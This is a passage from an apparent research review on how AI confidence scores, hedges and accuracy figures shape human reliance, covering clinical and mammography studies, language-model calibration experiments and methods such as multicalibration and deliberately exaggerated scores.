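The researchers counted a case as an override if its score was below a threshold. The weights and the threshold depended on how clear the model rated its reasoning. For moderately clear reasoning, the weights were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the threshold was 0.65.

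The formula itself makes overrides rare when confidence is high. If the confidence term has its maximum value of 1 and the diagnosis has the preferred length, a similarity of only 0.1 to the recorded diagnosis gives a score of 0.60 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.73, which is high enough for the diagnosis to be accepted. If the confidence term has its minimum value of 0.5, the similarity must be more than 0.83.

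The drop from 87.64% to 33.29% came from repeated adjustments to the system, including its thresholds, and not from a change in anyone's behavior. (The paper gives the 1.7% as 390 of 2,298 cases, which would be 17%. Its totals imply about 40 cases, which agrees with 1.7%.)

Even if real doctors had made the overrides, fewer of them would not show better decisions, because the override rate, like the switch rate, counts rejections of good and bad advice alike. If an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases, a doctor who accepts every answer has an override rate of zero and makes 25 mistakes, while one who corrects only the errors has a rate of 25% and makes none. Yu and colleagues plan to compare their results with physicians' real-time decisions.

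### Mammograms sorted by risk

A hospital can also use case-level scores without asking clinicians to interpret them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide chest X-rays between radiologists and the AI, based on how radiologists behaved in their experiment. The best policy rarely gave a radiologist the AI's prediction. It assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without the prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis was treated as extremely harmful, radiologists would read only 51% of the cases.

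A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested a more cautious division of work between AI and radiologists in routine breast-cancer screening, in which at least one radiologist still read every examination. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

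The next table combines their results with the final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

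| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

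The AI group had 29% more cancers detected than the control group, with 44% fewer readings. The trial met its main aim, which was to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than in the control group. The rate was lower in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The risk score ranks women by how suspicious their mammograms look and is not a confidence score. The software's makers set it so that about a tenth of examinations fall into each level. A score of 10 does not mean that the software is sure there is a cancer. If about 5,300 women in the AI group had that score, and all 338 cancers found at screening were among them, only about 6% of these women would have had one. As a yes-or-no prediction, even a score of 10 would usually mean "no cancer", though with less confidence than a score of 1.

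The improvement also came from several changes made together. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score, and for scores of 8 and above they could switch on marks around suspicious areas after their first look. They also had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Any of these could have contributed to the higher detection rate, while the lower workload came mainly from the sorting. The trial supports this way of organizing screening, but it doesn't show which display works best, because no group saw the AI's findings with an overall accuracy figure in place of the risk score.

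### How a clinic could compare displays

Records of routine use cannot easily fill this gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), for example, measured how often 169 radiologists agreed with an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but agreement alone does not show selective reliance. Measuring a score's effect on selective reliance would require readings with and without a score, and the correct diagnosis for each.

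A simple method from the Swedish trial could provide the first part. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. A clinic could do the same to decide whether the screen shows the AI's answer with only its overall accuracy or with a confidence score too. Each radiologist would then work with both displays, so differences in skill would affect the comparison less.

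The correct diagnoses are harder to obtain. Only five or six women per 1,000 have cancer, so even a trial of 106,000 could not measure the effect on interval cancers precisely, and two versions of a display would probably differ by less than the two screening methods did. An experiment using past cases with known results would need far fewer readings, because researchers could include more cancers and more cases where the AI was wrong. It could measure how each display affects reliance on correct and wrong advice. Researchers would still need to test whether the effect lasts under the time pressure of a real clinic, where cancers are rare and most warnings are false alarms.

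## Confidence stated by language models

Most participants in the studies so far saw a confidence score next to each answer. People who ask a language model a question usually see only text, with no probability for the answer and no accuracy figure for that kind of question. They therefore judge the model's confidence from the answer's wording, tone and length. How much this helps depends on how closely those cues match the model's chance of being right.

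### Probabilities, stated numbers and hedges

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities can serve as a confidence score. Suppose the letters A, B, C and D get probabilities of 0.25, 0.12, 0.40 and 0.10, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.13. Dividing C's probability by the total for the four letters, 0.87, gives an internal confidence of 46% in C.

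A model can word the same answer to an open-ended question in many ways, so the probability of its exact words is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Researchers can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability it assigns to "true".

A model can also state its confidence as a number when asked. It generates "80%" as text, like the rest of its answer, so the number need not match any internal probability. Unless they ask for a number, most users see confidence expressed through verbal hedges such as "I'm not sure". *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares hedges and stated numbers with abstention, in which the model declines to answer.

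### What users infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of its internal confidence a model conveys to users. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the model's internal confidence.

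| Model and questions | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The researchers call the difference between the two columns the discrimination gap. It was between 0.14 and 0.19, and people did only slightly better than chance. The paper also shows a calibration gap in a graph. With all three models, the expected calibration error was much lower for the internal confidence than for people's estimates. With GPT-3.5, people's error was about 0.29, mostly because they overestimated how often the model was right.

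Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to better results on everyday questions would naturally overestimate the models' accuracy. A stated accuracy figure could have corrected this by letting participants lower every estimate, but it would not have narrowed the discrimination gap.

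A second experiment, with 179 people, tested the wording and length of the models' explanations. The researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal confidence. The explanations were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), short (34 words) or just a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

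People's estimates rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", so they understood the hedges. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text did not help them recognize correct answers (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. They add that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, so the training may produce answers that sound too convincing.

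To estimate the effect of wording that matches a model's internal confidence, the researchers reanalyzed these responses. They divided internal confidence into low, medium and high, and kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the level. For all three models, people's estimates in this subset were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a model whose wording matched throughout, so the reanalysis can't show whether people would learn to rely on such wording over time.

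Matched wording did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer to each question after seeing the model's. They repeated the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Like the participants in the income task, they knew too little to use a warning.

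### Models rarely hedge when they are wrong

Steyvers and colleagues told the models how sure to sound. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) looked at the hedges that models use without being told to. They asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 142 factual questions. The cloud service they used did not return internal probabilities, so they had only the text, as a user would.

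The models hedged, with words such as "I think" or "might", on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, which gives an AUC of 0.56. Even a user who interpreted every hedge perfectly would therefore have learned little about which answers to trust. The models were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, so they might hedge more in ordinary conversation.

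Users may also interpret a hedge differently from how the model uses it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of likelihood. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 30% chance and a user takes it to mean 15%, the user will be misled even when the model's estimate is right.

### Numbers, words and no score

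If a chatbot's hedges are vague and rare, it could show a number instead. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing uncertainty with a plain answer. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on doubtful words. The model generated the percentages as text when prompted, while the highlighting used its internal probabilities. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web.

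| Display | Underreliance | Overreliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 17% | 52% | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 23% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Percentage for each step | 18% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 11% | 57% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. People shown highlighted words agreed with the model significantly more often than those shown plain answers, and the table suggests they accepted more of both its right and wrong answers. People shown a single percentage accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones, but their four-point loss in accuracy is well within the margin of error of about seven points. The scores may also have carried little information, because the researchers balanced the eight questions by correctness and level of uncertainty.

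People who saw percentages for individual steps clicked on a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and they searched the web less. Always following the model would have given 50% accuracy, so any accuracy above that came from what people knew or looked up. A display that makes people look up less could deprive them of the complementary knowledge they need to benefit from a confidence score.

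Confidence expressed in numbers and in words had similarly small effects in a much larger experiment. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about houseplants, physics or a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw high or low confidence expressed as a percentage (85% or 30%), a label, or a phrase in the answer itself. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference did not vary significantly with the format.

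People's impressions of the answer changed little for a drop in stated confidence from 85% to 30%. One reason may be that people understand "confidence" differently. In interviews with eight other people, some took it to mean the chance that the answer was correct, some took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked. The experiment measured impressions of a single answer, so it does not show whether people would have acted on the score.

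First-person hedges may influence behavior more than impersonal ones. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Verbal ratings also had a large effect in the logic-puzzle experiment.

People in a fact-checking task used a language model's verdict more often when its stated certainty was above 50%. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents of evidence. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. They used it 63% of the time when the certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was below.

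The researchers balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. Participants could still largely tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Most did this by reading the documents, and 64% opened both for every claim. Participants said that the evidence had influenced 68% of their decisions and the certainty figure 31%. Each level of certainty covered only four claims, so some of the 16-point difference may come from the claims themselves. Every participant saw a certainty figure, so the study doesn't show how people would have decided without one.

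### Trivia teams with AI teammates

People who use several models can compare the models' answers as well as their confidence scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems built on language models. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer before seeing the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team then gave a final answer.

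The teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% in the end. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The researchers report that teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the relevant cases and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%.

Confidence scores contributed little to this success. They predicted switching only weakly. An observer who watched recordings of the discussions found that teams cited a score in just 2.2% of decisions. Decisions that followed a score were right 52.3% of the time, but this figure is rough because it is based on only about 30 of the 1,440 recorded decisions.

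The players had good reason to pay little attention to the scores, because when a team and an AI disagreed, choosing between them by the AI's confidence worked hardly better than chance. Scores from different systems were also not comparable, so even a score that can be informative about one system's answers can mislead someone who compares it with another system's. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

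Teams relied far more on agreement between the AIs, which they cited in 54.8% of decisions. Agreement usually helped, but teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong one. When one AI repeated the team's mistake, the team failed to adopt the correct answer in 64.5% of cases. In Mishra, Holstein and colleagues' *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people also followed an AI's advice on used-car prices more often when they could see that its assessments of the photos and of the specifications agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time either way.

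Other questions in the tournaments tested delegation. An AI teammate could answer these on its own unless the team had muted it beforehand, so players had to decide without seeing its answer. The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they muted it. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AIs when they did than they would have by leaving them active, although 73% of muting decisions came later than they should have. Observed accuracy had a similar influence in the speed-dating experiments. But every team in the tournaments saw confidence scores, so the results do not show how teams would have done without them.

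### How informative current models' signals are

Many of the models in these experiments are old. Newer models are more accurate, but they still cannot fully separate their right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that the AUC of models' confidence is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

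In an example from the same paper, a model is wrong on 25% of questions, and cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would also remove more than half of its correct ones. The exact loss depends on the AUC. If the evidence is normally distributed, as in the dot task, the model would lose just under half of its correct answers at an AUC of 0.85 and about 85% at 0.75.

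A recent model gave a similar result on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and state its chance for each. The model then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its stated chances had an AUC of 0.714. The AUC might have been higher if the list had included conjectures that the model rated itself less than 50% likely to settle.

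The same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% but was right only 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but underconfident, stating an average of only 89.3%. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the best-calibrated model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, was also underconfident, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

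Another measure shows how often a model guesses when it does not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, most leading models seldom decline and so give many wrong answers.

The "hallucination rate" published by Artificial Analysis measures abstention, not calibration. A model that answers every question has a rate of 100%, even if it attaches a perfectly calibrated confidence score to each answer. A model can also reach a rate of zero by declining every question, although it then gives users no answers at all.

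The rate also differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 20. That makes 12 wrong answers, or 13% of all its answers. Another model gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 10% of the other 60. That makes six wrong answers, which is also 13% of its total. Someone who reads only the answers would find the two models equally reliable, even though their rates are 60% and 10%.

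When an AI sometimes abstains, people can treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it at random. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while those who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so the experiment shows an effect on underreliance but can't show one on overreliance.

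### Benchmark scores as accuracy figures

The closest thing to a stated accuracy for a chatbot is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. This score is a good estimate of the accuracy users will get only if their questions resemble those in the test, and even small differences between them can matter a great deal.

Sadi and colleagues asked each question in two forms, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, one version asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the other asked only about "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. Accuracy on the rest was 48%, compared with 61% for the complete versions. The drop was 18 points for one model and three for another, so a user could not correct a benchmark score by subtracting a fixed amount. The models rarely hedged on wrong answers,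 and did so about as often for incomplete questions as for complete ones, so their wording gave little warning.

Extra material can have a similar effect. Sánchez asked six leading models 41 questions about a set of financial documents. The models answered 83% to 89% of the questions correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when it held the full set. GPT-5.6 Sol tied for the lowest score on the small folder and had the second highest on the full one, but with only 41 questions, such differences in rank are uncertain.

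Accuracy also varied widely within the test. With the full folder, the models correctly answered at least 92% of questions that required two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those that required five. Users who relied on a single score for the whole test would trust the model too little on the easy questions and too much on the hard ones.

An organization could get a better accuracy figure than a benchmark's by grading a model's answers to questions from the organization's own past work. With 100 graded answers, it would know the model's accuracy to within about eight percentage points, provided that future questions were similar. If it also asked the model to state its confidence in each answer, it could check whether correct answers had higher scores than wrong ones, which a benchmark's accuracy figure does not show.

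## Scores adjusted to the person who reads them

An organization that has checked a model's scores against past results can recalibrate them. But even a perfectly calibrated score may be wrong to show, because people do not use scores as an ideal reader would. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose adjusting the scores to the user's own confidence while keeping them calibrated. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, instead tested exaggerated scores, hoping to overcome people's reluctance to take advice.

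### How a calibrated score can mislead a sensible reader

In the model by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, a person judges each case before seeing the AI's score. The person and the AI each give a probability for the same outcome, such as that a patient is ill, so a score of 15% here means the AI is 85% confident that the patient is healthy. The model assumes that if either probability is higher and the other is no lower, the person is at least as inclined to treat the patient.

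The researchers prove that calibrated scores can prevent such a person from making the best decisions. In an invented example, a doctor sees 60 patients and should treat those who are more likely than not to be ill.

| | AI's score is 15% | AI's score is 60% | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor is less worried | 3 of 30 ill (10%) | 8 of 10 ill (80%) | 11 of 40 ill (27.5%) |
| Doctor is more worried | 3 of 10 ill (30%) | 4 of 10 ill (40%) | 7 of 20 ill (35%) |
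| All patients | 6 of 40 ill (15%) | 12 of 20 ill (60%) | 18 of 60 ill (30%) |

The bottom row shows that the AI's scores are calibrated, and the right-hand column shows that the doctor's worry is informative too. But among patients with a score of 60%, illness is twice as common when the doctor is less worried. This could happen if a conspicuous but often harmless symptom both worries the doctor and raises the AI's score. When the score is high but the doctor is not worried, something else must have raised the score, perhaps a test result the doctor overlooked.

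The best policy is to treat only the ten patients in the 80% cell, which gives the right decision for 48 of the 60 patients (80%). A sensible doctor would never do this, because it means treating less worrying patients and sending home more worrying ones with the same score. The best such a doctor can do is follow the AI and treat everyone with a score of 60%, which is right for 46 patients (77%).

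A better AI would not necessarily solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the problem can arise even when the score is the exact probability of illness given all the information the AI has, because the doctor's worry also depends on information the AI lacks.

### Human alignment and multicalibration

The property missing from the example is what the researchers call human alignment. Let p be the person's probability and s the AI's score. The scores are aligned with the person, up to an error α, if

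P(ill | p, s) − P(ill | p′, s′) ≤ α whenever p ≤ p′ and s ≤ s′

With perfect alignment, α is zero, and if the doctor and the AI both give one patient a higher chance of illness than another, that patient is never less likely to be ill. (The full definition ignores up to a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence.) In the table, α is 0.4, the difference between 80% and 40%.

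With perfect alignment, a sensible person can always reach the best possible decisions. With an alignment error of α, the best sensible policy loses at most 2.5α in accuracy if all mistakes are equally bad. This limit is very loose. For the 60 patients, it allows a loss of 100 percentage points, but the actual loss is about three.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the scores within each level of the person's own confidence, not just on average. This is called multicalibration, and fairness researchers developed it to keep scores accurate for each of many groups of people. For the 60 patients, it replaces the two scores with four. When the doctor is less worried, 15% becomes 10% and 60% becomes 80%. When the doctor is more worried, 15% becomes 30% and 60% becomes 40%. The doctor can now treat every patient with a score above 50% and be right 80% of the time.

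The new scores of 80% and 40% are still calibrated, but they take account of the doctor's opinion as well as the record, whereas the old 60% was based on the record alone. A doctor who treats the new score as an independent second opinion and averages it with their own will count their own opinion twice. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made a similar mistake when they ignored the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. With perfect multicalibration, the doctor should simply act on the score, which leaves the system to combine the two judgments.

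The method also needs a lot of data. The person has to state their confidence in every case before seeing a score, and the developer needs past cases with known outcomes for each combination of confidence and score. Four levels of confidence and five bands of scores make 20 combinations. Estimating the rate in each to within a standard error of five points takes about 100 cases per combination, or 2,000 in all. Halving the error takes four times as many.

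Few users will have judged 2,000 cases with known outcomes, so a developer would probably have to pool data from many people. Pooling works only if people who report the same confidence are right about equally often. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that methods designed specifically for alignment could need less data than multicalibration.

### How often scores are misaligned

To see whether misalignment occurs in practice, the researchers reanalyzed 15,063 answers from 471 Americans. The participants had judged when paintings were made, identified cities in photographs, spotted sarcasm in online comments or guessed incomes from census records. In each task they gave an answer with a probability, saw the AI's probability and could then revise their own.

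Whatever their own confidence, people moved further towards an outcome when the AI gave it a higher probability, as the model assumes. The scores were almost perfectly aligned in the city task, with one violation. The other three tasks had more violations, and the income task had the most, where the largest was about 30 points. People with the AI's help outperformed the AI alone only in the city task.

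This seems to support the theory, but four tasks are very few, and their results do not consistently fit it. In the badly misaligned income task, people with AI help almost equaled the AI, with an AUC of 0.799 against 0.800. In the much better aligned painting task, they scored well below it, at 0.820 against 0.867. Each task also had only about 32 questions spread over eight bands of AI scores, or around four per band, so one trick question can produce a violation. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also advise caution, because they compared different tasks and did not vary alignment within one.

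### A card game with 703 participants

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) varied how closely the AI's confidence aligned with people's own in a later experiment, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. They recruited 703 people for an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. They guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile and gave their probability that it was red. Then they saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. A correct final guess won a point, a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth 12 pence.

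The AI's scores were calibrated by design, because each score appeared with two piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer by the same amount. An AI playing alone would be right 73% of the time, averaged over all the scores, compared with 66% to 68% for people's first guesses.

The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw, not the AI's scores. One group saw a fair sample. A second saw a sample that leaned towards the AI's score, so among piles with the same score, those with more red cards tended to look less red. This pattern, also seen in the patient example, gave the worst alignment. A third group saw a sample that leaned away from the score. Each group had about 100 people. A fourth group saw the same kind of sample as the second, but with multicalibrated scores based on data from another 302 participants.

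In the table, a "good" guess is the color that makes up most of the pile, whether or not the drawn card had that color. The last two columns compare each group with the one that had the worst alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured the calibration errors on the rounds people played and reported them in the preprint.

| Cards shown | Largest violation of alignment | Expected calibration error | Good final guesses after a bad first guess | Good final guesses after a good first guess |
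|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 | at least 15 points more | 1 to 2 points fewer |
| Leaning away from the score | 0.10 | 0.090 | at least 15 points more | 1 to 2 points fewer |
| Leaning towards the score | 0.20 | 0.036 | – | – |
| Leaning towards, scores multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 | 2 points more | 2 points more |

Groups with better alignment therefore made better decisions overall, provided that first guesses were bad in more than about 12% of rounds. Calibration does not explain the difference, because the group with the worst alignment had better-calibrated scores than the other two groups with unadjusted scores.

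Alignment may not explain the 15 points either, because the groups also differed in how often people shared the AI's mistakes. Suppose slightly more than half the cards in a pile are red and the AI's score is 46%. A sample that leans towards the score will show mostly black cards, so the person guesses black. The AI's score also points to black, so it gives the person no reason to change the guess. When the sample leans away from the score, a bad first guess usually comes from a pile where the score points to the right color, so the AI can correct the person. The researchers found that people and the AI disagreed more in the better aligned groups. They also calculated that the best result a sensible player could achieve was almost the same in every group, so the limit in their theorem cannot account for a gap this large.

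The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison, because both groups saw the same kind of sample and only the scores differed. The gain between them was two points. The evidence for a gain is strong in rounds with a good first guess but weak in rounds with a bad one, where the probability of any improvement was about 72%.

Two points are worth very little in money. If every pile were 60% one color, a good guess would win 60% of the time and a bad one 40%. Two more good guesses in every hundred would then raise the share of wins by 0.4 points, or about two pence over 24 rounds. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from more data and finer score bands, since multicalibration had removed less than half of the largest violation. But their data were unusually good because they knew the exact share of red cards in every pile, while a hospital would know only whether each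 patient turned out to be ill.

The instructions may also have affected how people used the scores. Participants read that the AI saw the whole pile but might make errors. In fact, its score gave only about as much information as 13 cards, fewer than the 21 that people saw themselves.

### Learning a good policy faster

Alignment might also make it easier to learn when to follow an AI. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study a learner who sees the outcome after every decision. They measure the learner's regret, the total payoff it loses compared with someone who used the best policy from the start.

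Let H be the number of levels of the person's confidence, B the number of possible AI scores and T the number of decisions. Every learning method has some situation in which its expected regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, the researchers' method keeps expected regret to the order of √(H × T × log T). Going from 10 possible scores to 100 roughly triples the first bound and leaves the second unchanged.

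Perfect alignment reduces the best policy to one cut-off for each level of the person's confidence. With four confidence levels and 100 possible scores, the learner has to find only four cut-offs. Without alignment, it may have to learn 400 separate decisions, where an outcome at a score of 70% gives no information about what to do at 71%.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method on data from the card game and the four online tasks. It had lower regret than a method that learned every combination separately, except in the income task. It only requires that, at each level of the person's confidence, the outcome becomes more likely as the AI's score rises. This condition is weaker than alignment, so the method succeeded even with the worst aligned card group. The 60 patients also meet the condition, so a doctor could learn to treat at a score of 60% when less worried and never to treat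 when more worried, even though that policy seems odd.

These learners were algorithms, so the result does not show that people would learn faster. It also depends on seeing the outcome of every decision, and a lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Exaggerating scores on purpose

Vodrahalli and colleagues start from a different weakness, people's tendency to give advice too little weight. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, knows it, and follows the AI only when its score is more than ten points above their own confidence. This person will not follow an AI that is right 75% of the time and accurately shows 75%. If it shows 81% instead, the person follows it and becomes five points more accurate.

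The team first collected data from 246 people on the same four kinds of task: paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people. After seeing this advice, participants changed their response only about half the time. From these data the researchers trained two small neural networks, one to predict whether a person would change their response and the other by how much.

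They then looked for the scores that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. If z is the log odds that the AI gives to its chosen answer, the displayed score is σ(az + b). Platt scaling uses the same formula but fits a and b to match the AI's accuracy, whereas the team fitted them to improve people's final answers. With a = 1 and b = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The AI's answer and the order of its scores stay the same.

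In the main experiment, 50 Americans per task saw either the original scores or the exaggerated ones. Participants' accuracy improved with the exaggerated scores in nearly all the tasks, and it improved most in those where the AI was most accurate. The researchers repeated two of the tasks with 50 British participants each.

| Task | People alone | AI | Extra accuracy with exaggerated scores (UK) |
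|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 8.5 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 1.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | not tested |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% | not tested |

Across both countries, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = .009). But the AI was more accurate than people in every task, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy. A further test with 100 people, using the paintings, suggests that the exaggerated scores worked this way. After adjustment for differences in first answers, the AI's help raised accuracy by 29.1 points among participants who saw the same very high score for every answer, 28.5 points among those who saw the exaggerated scores, and 19.0 points among those who saw the original scores. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, but there is no sign that the exaggerated scores made people more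 selective about when to follow the AI.

Vodrahalli and colleagues still prefer their formula to the constant score, because it led more people to reconsider their answers. A correct accuracy figure might have worked just as well. When the researchers first collected data, they told participants the advice was about 80% accurate. If they used the same figure in the main experiment, it understated the AI's accuracy on paintings by ten points.

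Exaggerated scores can do harm when an AI is only slightly better than its users, as they did in the city-photograph experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*. The same exaggerated score also cannot suit everyone. The 81% score helps the reluctant person above, but someone who is right 78% of the time and takes scores at face value will follow the AI even though it is less accurate than they are. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method depends on an accurate model of how people behave, and suggest allowing for errors in that model when choosing the scores.

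### When users learn or change

The participants never found out which answers were right, and in the model, people respond to scores the same way throughout. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct a distorted scale when they get feedback, so the benefit of exaggerating scores could fade with use.

Multicalibrated scores have a related problem, because seeing an AI's confidence changes people's own. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people made 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. Their average confidence moved towards the AI's average of 80% while they worked with it, and stayed closer to that figure afterwards. Their accuracy did not change. More confident people were slightly more accurate in the first stage, but confidence and accuracy were not significantly related in the later stages. Scores fitted to first-stage confidence would therefore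 have been out of date by the second stage.

Immediate feedback weakened this drift. A developer can also collect the data while people use the AI, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did in the card game, or keep updating the scores. The 2026 learning paper mentions methods for continuous recalibration, but its own analysis assumes that alignment stays fixed.

If an AI's confidence influences people's own, they might learn caution from a cautious display. *As Confidence Aligns* suggests giving overconfident users an AI that expresses less confidence, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tests a similar approach. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practiced with the correct answers, then with an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities,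 which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

Only the group with the cautious scores became better calibrated. Its average squared calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups. The novices had learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells were hard to judge. The researchers tested them in the same session, so the effect may not last. Still, making people more cautious and persuading them to follow good advice may require opposite scores, which a single display cannot provide.

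### Whether an exaggerated score deceives

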